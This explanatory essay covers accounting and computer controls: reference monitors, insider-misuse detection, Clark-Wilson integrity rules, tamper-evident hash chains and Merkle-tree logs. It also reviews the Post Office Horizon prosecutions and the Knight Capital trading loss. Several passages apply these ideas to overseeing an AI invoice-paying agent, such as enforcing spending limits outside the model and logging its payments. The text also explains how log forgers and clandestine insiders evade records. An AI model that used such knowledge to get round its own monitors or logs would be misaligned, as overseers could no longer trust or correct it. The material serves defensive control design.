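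General controls don't make a program correct, however. They protect a wrong overtime rule just as well as a right one. They also depend on senior managers wanting them to work, and at Equity Funding the senior managers wanted the false records.

### The statutes of 1977 and 2002

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 turned some of this professional advice into law. After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable payments, and many had disguised them in their accounts. Besides banning bribes to foreign officials, the Act required companies with publicly traded securities to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They also had to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance on four points:

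- employees carry out transactions only as management has authorised
- the company records them well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets
- only authorised people have access to the assets
- someone compares the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and deals with any difference

The last point would have covered the loans, bonds and policies at Equity Funding. But the Act didn't require an annual report on whether the controls worked. In 1979 the SEC proposed requiring such a report from management, but it withdrew the proposal a year later.

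Congress took up financial controls again in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and its outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Larger companies began complying in late 2004, and Congress later exempted the smallest from the auditor requirement.

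Under the 2007 auditing standard, an auditor who has tested an automated check once may rely on that result in later years, provided that the general controls over program changes and access still work and the check itself has not changed. If those general controls fail, the auditor has to test the check again.

### What the section 404 audits cost and found

In a survey by Financial Executives International, a trade association, 217 companies with average revenues of about $5 billion spent an average of $4.36 million on their first year of compliance. A survey published by the SEC in 2009 found that the average cost for companies subject to both parts of the section fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after regulators relaxed the rules in 2007. Both surveys relied on figures from the companies, which had a reason to make the cost look high.

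In the first year, auditors found that roughly one company in six had a material weakness, a gap in its controls that could let a serious error into the accounts. Bonnie Klamm and Marcia Watson (2009) found that companies with weaknesses in their computer controls reported more weaknesses elsewhere and more errors in their accounts. This fits the idea that other controls depend on general ones, although badly run companies may just do everything worse.

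It is harder to tell how many weaknesses the audits missed. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because of control failures. Only a minority had reported a weakness while the accounts were wrong, and in most cases management had declared the failing controls effective. The sample contains only companies whose errors came to light, so it can't show how often clean reports are wrong in general.

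## Access rules and tamper-evident logs, 1972–2013

By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, because keeping a separate machine for each level of secrecy was expensive. It commissioned a study from a consultant, James Anderson, and a panel of specialists. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) estimated that secure shared machines might cut the cost of running the systems that handled classified data by 20 to 40 per cent. The main obstacle was that an authorised user might write a program to take control of the machine, and locks, guards and encrypted lines only protected against outsiders.

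### A check that every access must pass

Operating systems of the time guarded against accidents, but as far as Anderson knew, teams of programmers who deliberately tried to break in had always succeeded. Repairing the holes they found did not prove a system secure, and neither would a failed attack, because another team might still find a way in.

Anderson's alternative was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. For the company with 200 invoices, part of the list might look like this:

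| User | Supplier file | Payments file | Payment program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | Read, write | No access | No access |
| Invoice agent | Read | Read, write | Run |
| Auditor | Read | Read | No access |

The monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it. If the designers exempt a program, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same requirements.
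- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being able to prove it correct.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so many accesses went unchecked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams had also broken into it. Anderson thought the other commercial systems were no better.

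The third requirement is another reason to enforce an agent's spending limits outside the language model, because nobody can test the model completely. A short program that checks each payment request could meet the requirements, provided the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

The reference monitor depends on other safeguards to identify each user correctly and to protect the building and the communication lines. It also does not check what an authorised user writes. The invoice agent has permission to write to the payments file, so the monitor will let it record £48,000 instead of £4,800.

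### Searching the records for misuse

Anderson returned to the subject of authorised users in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980), a study for a customer whose computers already kept audit trails. The study found that these records came from software meant for billing and accounting. Most of the reports went to the data-processing staff, although programmers on that staff could often open files directly without leaving a trace in the application's log.

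The study proposed that a program should search the records each day for unusual behaviour and report it to a security officer. It distinguished three kinds of insider by how hard they are to find:

- A masquerader uses someone else's password. His sessions come on top of the real user's, so they may show up as work at odd hours or in unusual amounts.
- A legitimate user misuses his own access. He may be visible if he copies thousands of records, but no statistical test is likely to notice two extra ones.
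- A clandestine user takes control of the operating system and turns off the recording. Anderson called him "the little man who isn't there".

To find a masquerader, the program needs a profile of the real user's normal behavior. One trial measure was the sum of the squared differences between a person's hourly logon counts on two days. Five users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107. The study would have reported the two users with the highest scores, though they may simply have kept irregular hours. The method can't detect use at an unusual time if the real user logs on at all hours.

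The prototype also flagged any session in which a measure, such as the amount of data transferred, was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. If the measure follows a normal distribution, about 1 per cent of sessions are that far from the average, although the study put them in the "five percent range". At that rate, 10,000 honest sessions would produce about 100 false alarms on each measure, and someone would have to investigate them.

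Anderson suggested a different defence against the clandestine user, in which each major part of the machine would have its own audit trail, ideally kept by a separate small computer. An intruder would then have to suppress several records at once, though the security officer would also have more records to read. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* later developed the statistical approach into a general design for detecting break-ins as they happen.

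### Bookkeeping as computer rules

Military rules mainly restrict who may read secrets, but businesses often care more about whether their records are right and who can change them. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned bookkeeping practice into a set of rules for computers. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the workshop that computing societies and government agencies held in response that October.

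The Clark-Wilson model has five main parts:

- Protected data are the records that must stay correct, such as the supplier file and the payments ledger.
- Approved procedures are the only way to change protected data. Someone has to check beforehand that each procedure, given correct records, leaves them correct, as a double entry leaves debits equal to credits.
- Integrity checks test whether the protected data are correct at a particular moment. A trial balance is a simple one.
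- Permitted combinations specify which user may run which procedure on which data.
- A log receives enough information from every procedure for a reader to reconstruct what it did. Procedures can add entries to the log but not remove them.

The combinations are stricter than Anderson's list, which lets the invoice agent write to the payments file with any program it can run. Under Clark-Wilson, the agent can change that file only by running the approved payment procedure:

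| User | Procedure | Protected data |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clerk | Enter an order | Purchase orders |
| First records clerk | Propose new bank details | Pending changes |
| Second records clerk | Confirm details after telephoning the supplier | Supplier file |
| Invoice agent | Pay a matched invoice | Payments ledger |
| Manager | Release a payment above £10,000 | Payments ledger |

An invoice arrives from outside, so it does not count as protected data, and any procedure that uses it must either check it or reject it. If the agent submits an amount of £48,000, the payment procedure compares it with the purchase order, which is for £4,800, and rejects it. This check works only when there is a purchase order, and an electricity bill may not have one.

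The procedure can also prevent the double payment by marking the invoice as "sent" before contacting the bank and never resending a marked invoice. If the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive, the invoice stays marked until someone asks the bank what happened.

The table helps against the fraudster's bank details because it gives the agent no procedure for changing the supplier file. If the company lets each records clerk both propose and confirm changes, to cover for holidays, the confirming procedure has to check that a different clerk proposed the change. But no program can verify that the second clerk made the telephone call.

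Much therefore depends on the people who approve the procedures and combinations. Clark and Wilson barred anyone who approves a procedure from running it, much as COSO later separated the job of changing an AI's settings from that of approving its output. The integrity checks give some protection against a bad approval because a company can compare its data with its actual stock and money, as the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains.

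### Chaining the entries of a log

Even when procedures can only add to a log, the machine's administrator may be able to copy the file, edit an entry and replace the original with the altered copy. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function to make such a change detectable. The function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the commonly used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

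In a hash chain, the software calculates a new hash for each entry from the previous hash and the entry itself:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. We can see the effect by hand if we replace H with a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment and keeps the last three digits. Suppose h(0) is 0 and somebody later changes the second payment from £85 to £95.

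| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | £85 | 925 | 935 |
| 3 | £240 | 715 | 785 |
| 4 | £60 | 065 | 555 |

If the forger doesn't change the stored hashes, an auditor who recalculates them finds a mismatch at entry 2. If he corrects only the hash of entry 2 to 935, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because 935 and £240 give 785, not 715. He has to replace every later hash as well.

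With the toy rule, it is easier for him to change the third payment to £170, which brings the chain back to 715 and leaves everything after it intact. The hash totals on punched-card batches had the same weakness. A cryptographic hash function is built so that nobody can find such a compensating change.

The chain still does not protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can change entry 2 and recalculate all the later hashes, which takes an ordinary computer seconds for a million short entries. The new chain is consistent, so an auditor who sees only that file cannot detect the change.

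The remedy, often called anchoring, is to store a hash where the forger cannot reach it. The company might send the latest hash to its auditor each evening. In the example, the auditor would hold 065 and the rebuilt chain would end in 555, so the mismatch would expose the forgery. One 32-byte hash is enough to reveal changes to any entry up to that point, but the administrator can still rewrite or delete later entries without detection until the next hash is sent.

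### Time-stamps that the issuer cannot backdate

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, developed linked hashes to prove when someone had written a document. An inventor, for example, might want to show that a notebook page existed before a rival's patent application. A notary could stamp a digital file with the date, but a dishonest notary could use last year's date. Haber and Stornetta (1991) designed the method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* to prevent backdating even when the time-stamping service colludes with the customer.

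In Haber and Stornetta's linking scheme, the customer sends the time-stamping service only a hash, so the document stays private. The service returns a signed certificate that includes the time and a link to the certificates it issued before. To insert a backdated certificate, the service would have to change the links in all the later ones, but other customers already hold copies of those, which the service doesn't control.

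Stornetta (1992), writing with Haber and the mathematician Dave Bayer, explained how to show when a document was written. To show that it is no older than a certain date, its author includes something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's news. To show that it is no newer, the author uses the document to cause an event that other people observe, such as the printing of its hash in a newspaper. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta founded, later published hashes in the classified pages of The New York Times.

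The proof lasts only as long as people can find the published value. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hashes remaining reliably available.

### Logs on a machine that may be captured

A daily anchor does little to stop an attacker who breaks in at three in the afternoon from erasing the record of what he did at two. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addressed this case with secret keys that change after every entry.

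The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same secret key, K(0). For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a short authentication code that nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key with a one-way function, K(i+1) = H(K(i)), and destroys the old one. The trusted machine keeps K(0), so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

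Suppose the attacker takes over just after entry 500. He finds the key for entry 501 and can calculate all the later ones, but he cannot run the function backwards to get the key for entry 480. If he edits entry 480, its code will be wrong. He can cut the log off at entry 479, but he cannot write convincing replacements for the missing entries. Anyone who knows the machine was still working after that will see that the log stops too soon. The design also encrypts the old entries, so he cannot read them.

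From entry 501 onwards, the attacker can write whatever he likes, with valid codes. Kelsey stated in an email, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them. An investigator therefore needs other evidence of when the break-in happened, such as network records, before deciding which entries to trust.

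### Proving one entry in a million

To check a single entry against an anchored hash chain, an auditor must recalculate every link from that entry to the anchor. For an early entry in a million-entry log, the auditor needs nearly the whole log, including entries they may have no reason to see.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had devised a more economical structure in 1979. In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, an auditor who has entry 3 and a trusted copy of the root needs only three other hashes:

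1. Hash entry 3 and combine it with the hash of entry 4. The result covers entries 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2. The result covers entries 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, entry 3 belongs to the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. A billion entries would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

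*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) used Merkle trees to monitor certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate from one of these authorities to confirm that it has reached the real bank. Any authority that browsers trusted could issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, obtained a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran.

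Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates issued for their sites without their permission. The log's operator must provide two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof, like the 640-byte one above, shows that a certificate is in the tree. A consistency proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

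A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one containing a false certificate to show its victim and one without it to show everyone else. Each log would pass both tests. To expose the trick, people who have seen different logs need to compare roots, so a root that only the victim has seen is a poor reference for checking the log.

Certificate Transparency also addresses the risk that an event is never logged, which hashing alone cannot prevent. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), published by the internet standards body IETF, sets out the aim that browsers and other clients should eventually reject unlogged certificates. Authorities would then have to log any certificate they want to work. According to a more recent IETF draft, current policies often require at least two signed receipts from logs for each certificate. A receipt is initially a promise to add the certificate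 within a set time, so someone still has to check that the log operator does so.

### Unalterable storage in securities law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers, under Rule 17a-4, to preserve specified business records, many of them for three or six years. In 1997 it allowed brokers to keep these records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The industry calls this format WORM, for "write once, read many". The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares it to burning a CD.

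A firm could still replace an uneditable disc with a different one and throw the original away, so the old rule also required firms to number and date their storage media. Haber and Stornetta proposed time-stamping the data instead of the medium, so it would not matter which disc held the record.

WORM storage also suited many brokers badly because they ran their business on systems that they updated constantly, as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains. In October 2022 the SEC gave them a choice between WORM storage and a system that lets them recreate an original record after someone has altered or erased it. According to FINRA (2022), the brokers' self-regulatory body, the requirements for the second option include a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion. Firms had to comply from 3 May 2023, according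 to SEC staff.

The WORM option is meant to prevent changes to records, while the audit trail mainly helps detect them and is only as reliable as its own protection against tampering. The rule does not require brokers to use a hash chain or store a hash outside the firm.

According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the audit trail has to cover only the final records that the rules require, not drafts. For example, a broker must keep a daily list of purchases and sales, but the trail need not show each version of that list during the day. If software assembled the list, the trail might show that the final version had not changed without showing how the software produced it.

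### False entries and missing ones

Suppose the invoice company sends its auditor a hash every evening, and every link in the chain is correct. The log may still record the supplier's bill as £48,000 because the agent misread it. The chain preserves that mistake, which helps an investigator who wants to know what the agent did, but the log is not evidence of the amount on the invoice.

The log may also be missing a payment, for example if the software crashed after paying a supplier a second time but before recording it. Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree would reveal the omission, because both cover only the entries that were recorded. The company can find the payment by comparing the log with the bank statement.

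If Equity Funding had given an outside party a hash of its journals every evening, the journals its staff rebuilt in 1972 would not have matched those hashes. But the entries for the false loans would still have passed, because each would have been included in the hash for the day someone made it up.

The invoice company could deal with missing entries as Certificate Transparency does, by having its payment software refuse any payment that lacks a receipt from the log. A second payment to the supplier would then need its own entry before the money was sent. This works only if every payment passes through that software, as every access has to pass through Anderson's reference monitor. An employee who can pay a supplier directly through the bank's website can still leave the log incomplete.

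## Failures at the Post Office and Knight Capital, 1999–2026

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's computerised accounting system. That figure comes from the Law Gazette; lower figures of about 700 generally count only people the Post Office itself prosecuted, not those prosecuted by other authorities. Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, kept an archive of counter activity and protected it against alteration. But some of the entries were wrong, and the defendants could not examine the system to find out why.

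In 2012 an American stockbroker, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended share trading. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the underlying fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

### Four receipts for one pouch of cash

Subpostmasters run post office branches under contract. The contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office generally treated any shortfall shown by Horizon as such a loss.

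The software could create a shortfall by itself, as it did in October 2015 at Dalmellington in south-west Scotland. The branch there supplied cash to an outreach branch, a small part-time counter elsewhere:

1. Staff at the main branch entered £8,000 as sent, put the notes in a pouch and attached a barcode.
2. At the outreach branch, the user scanned the barcode and pressed Enter. Horizon added £8,000 to the cash the branch should hold and printed a receipt.
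3. The screen should then have closed, but it stayed open with the Enter key still active.
4. The user pressed Enter three more times. Each time, Horizon added another £8,000 and printed another receipt.
5. Horizon now expected £32,000 from this delivery. The pouch had contained £8,000, so the accounts showed a shortfall of £24,000.

Horizon should have rejected a pouch it had already accepted. The main branch's record still showed £8,000 going out, so comparing the records at both ends of the transfer would reveal the mistake. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicated pouches at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The Post Office or the branch had corrected 108 of them at the time, but nobody had traced the repeated corrections to a common cause.

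Other faults were harder for a subpostmaster to notice. One in 2010 affected about 60 branches. Each branch's screen showed balanced accounts, while the Post Office's central system showed a gain or a loss.

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and Mr Justice Fraser considered these faults and more than twenty other alleged ones in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). He held that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its successor still had a significant number of faults. In *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) wrote that the main lesson was that a party needs a realistic case backed by careful expert and factual evidence. They were the subpostmasters' barristers, so they had reason to stress how poorly the Post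 Office had done this.

A subpostmaster who suspected a fault depended on the Post Office to investigate it. Mrs Stubbs, one of the claimants, said that the Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation, but she never saw the result. In an earlier trial in the same case, the judge found that the investigation appeared to consist only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit", which he did not consider an investigation in any normal sense of the word. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* reproduces the passage.

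### Remote changes and the audit archive

For years the Post Office publicly denied that anyone outside a branch could alter its accounts. The 2019 trial established that Fujitsu's engineers could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, some of the transactions they inserted looked as though the person logged on at the counter had made them. When an engineer corrected one branch's figures in 2007, someone advised in Fujitsu's fault log against telling the branch.

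The engineers were generally repairing faulty data, and their access alone does not show how many shortfalls it caused. But the access weakened the prosecution's case, because an entry under a subpostmaster's user name no longer proved that she had made it.

Fujitsu put digital seals on its archived files, which could show that nobody had altered a file after the system stored it. The seals would not detect a transaction that an engineer had inserted before then, or the three extra deliveries at Dalmellington.

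The archive could still have helped many defendants, because it held more detail than the reports investigators normally used. The Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu. Its contract covered 720 requests a year, and any more cost extra. Subpostmasters could not make requests themselves. In many prosecutions the Post Office either never obtained the data or did not give it to the defence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because of failures in investigation and disclosure.

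The ordinary reports could also list the software's actions under a person's name. In 2012 Horizon automatically reversed a bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, after losing its connection, and the records that the Post Office usually consulted showed the reversal under the subpostmaster's name. A reader needed Fujitsu's fuller logs and some knowledge of how Horizon recovered from a lost connection to see that the software had made the reversal.

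### A presumption in the computer's favour

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, asked for views on replacing this rule with a presumption that computers work. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, the Post Office's criminal law division supported the change and called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament passed it in 1999.

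Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defence produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to show that the system was reliable, but that initial evidence is difficult for the defence to get.

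If the Post Office had prosecuted someone over the £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington, the defendant could have produced four receipts for one pouch. Her best evidence would have been the duplicated pouches at 87 other branches, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could find those. A subpostmaster whose shortfall left no trace on paper would have had no evidence to start from. PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025) notes that the party who has to challenge a computer record is often the one who knows least about the technology.

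Computer Weekly reports that an average of six subpostmasters or branch staff were convicted each year between 1991 and the year before Horizon arrived. The rate then rose by 766 per cent, to about 52 a year. This comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the presumption, because Horizon arrived at about the same time and also created shortfalls.

On 24 May 2024 the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed all the remaining convictions that met its conditions. Ministers accepted that this might clear some people who had stolen money. The records had been discredited, so the courts had no quick way to tell the guilty from the innocent.

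### Management, law or software

The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the presumption, mostly blames the people who used it. In a January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not protect anyone from a party that misleads the court. It also conceded that the scandal had exposed the presumption's limitations. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts more of the blame on the law, arguing that the presumption was always questionable because it rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission.

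It is unclear whether section 69 would have saved many defendants. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for the shop's tills, so the test did not require a computer expert. An assurance from Fujitsu that Horizon was working properly might have satisfied it. But the old rule would have required the prosecution to produce a witness whom the defence could question about the system.

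The ministry's explanation accounts for the Post Office's conduct better than the courts'. Judges and juries accepted Horizon's figures for about fifteen years, and the presumption meant that prosecutors seldom had to defend them. But the presumption did not prevent the Post Office from obtaining the archive data or telling defendants about known faults.

People also disagree about what the Post Office's managers knew. After the 2019 judgment, Bates told Computer Weekly that the Post Office had covered up Horizon's problems or been incompetently managed, or possibly both. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew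 or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. That finding does not establish how many of them actually knew.

According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the rest of the inquiry's final report could not appear before September 2026, and the police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

### Attempts to change the presumption

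In its 2025 call for evidence, the ministry suggested treating two kinds of computer evidence differently. PLC Magazine explains that some form of presumption would continue for material that a device merely records, such as text messages or photographs. For evidence that software generates, including AI output, the prosecution might have to prove that the software worked.

Horizon shows how hard it would be to make this distinction. Its entry for the pouch recorded a real key press, but the software calculated the £24,000 shortfall. An AI agent's transcript would raise the same problem, because it mixes a record of tool calls with text the model wrote.

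Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a first amendment in February, which would have restored section 69. A second amendment, in March, would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Under the second amendment, prosecutors would not have had to prove that every phone and camera worked.

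In the debates on this bill and earlier ones, the government objected that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence, so a heavier burden of proof could delay prosecutions. In the March debate, printed by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot answered with examples from a letter the minister had sent him. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence, a question that section 69 would not have settled either.

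Baroness Chakrabarti, who had moved the amendment, withdrew it after the minister offered to pursue the matter through court rules. On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). It approved some draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts are meant to promote compliance with existing sections on hearsay, which covers statements people made outside court, including information they typed into a computer. Those sections do not require proof that the program itself worked.

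The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, left the hearsay rules unchanged. The bill had become law without removing the presumption.

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture, a program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. He also said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon.

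### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

One of Knight's programs, SMARS, divided a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Until 2003 Knight used a SMARS function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. For an order of 1,000 shares in lots of 100, Power Peg would stop after the tenth lot. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. Nobody retested Power Peg because nobody was using it, but its code was still on the servers.

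In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from all eight SMARS servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required anyone to, so Knight lacked a basic general control over program changes.

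When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

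Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. These positions eventually cost it more than $460 million.

While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a reasonable first step after a bad installation. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair SMARS while it was trading.

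### Ninety-seven emails

The fault had been visible since about 8.01 that morning, when SMARS began receiving customer orders for trading before the official opening. An internal system then started sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

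The recipients may have had understandable reasons for not acting on the emails. The SEC does not say how many other automatic emails they received each morning, and "Power Peg disabled" could sound like good news about a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Each person in the group could also assume that somebody else would deal with the messages. But the emails averaged more than one a minute for an hour and a half, and a simple program could have detected that. The SEC concluded that a procedure linking the messages to Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

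Knight's existing alerts were accurate and early enough, so adding more would not have fixed this. Knight needed to give someone on duty the job of reading the alerts and the authority to keep SMARS off the market until the cause was clear.

The warnings after the market opened were harder to miss but no more effective. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, so the viewer had to remember the figure. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up in that account at an even rate, it would have passed its limit in about a second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to stop the orders.

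### Limits checked before each order

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule covers a broker's own trading as well as orders that customers send straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, which some brokers had been allowing without any checks.

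It requires software to check orders before they reach the market. Suppose a broker sets itself a limit of $100 million, holds $96 million of shares and has orders for another $3 million waiting at the exchanges. A new order for $2 million would take the total to $101 million, so the software must reject it. If the software counted only completed trades, it would calculate a total of $98 million and let the order through. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders.

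The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, except some regulatory ones it may assign to another broker. A customer who trades through the broker's connection therefore can't raise or turn off its own limit.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed a preset limit for the customer or the whole firm | Limits for some trading groups, but no automatic block linked to a limit for the whole firm |
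| Block orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what SMARS sent out |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete description that omitted one trading desk until July 2012 |
| Review the controls regularly, with an annual certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS, and a certificate with the wrong wording |

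Where Knight placed its checks mattered as much as how many it had. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, which then multiplied them. SMARS had a price cap, but it did not apply to these 212 orders. A control comparing what left SMARS with what had entered it would have shown thousands of trades for each parent order. For the same reason, approving the invoice agent's list in advance does not catch the double payment.

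The rule leaves the broker to choose a suitable limit, but a badly defined limit would have helped little. If Knight had subtracted the value of the shares it owed from the value of the shares it held, its exposure would have appeared to be only about $350 million.

### How Knight passed its own reviews

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm before the rule took effect and concluded that its controls were sufficient. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not examine what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so it could not identify missing controls.

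Staff then carried out periodic reviews, but they disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or just to confirm that it existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. According to the SEC, this was a drafting mistake that he did not notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error.

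Knight also received a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend disaster recovery test to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule and required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It held the firm responsible, not the technician, and thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. The rule covers controls, so the SEC's order deals less with whether Knight's programmers should have reused the old flag.

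### Who bore the loss

Knight lost its own money and could see within minutes that something was wrong. Its staff wanted to find the fault and had access to the servers, the code and the emails. More records would have made little difference. They needed an automatic limit and a clear rule for disconnecting SMARS.

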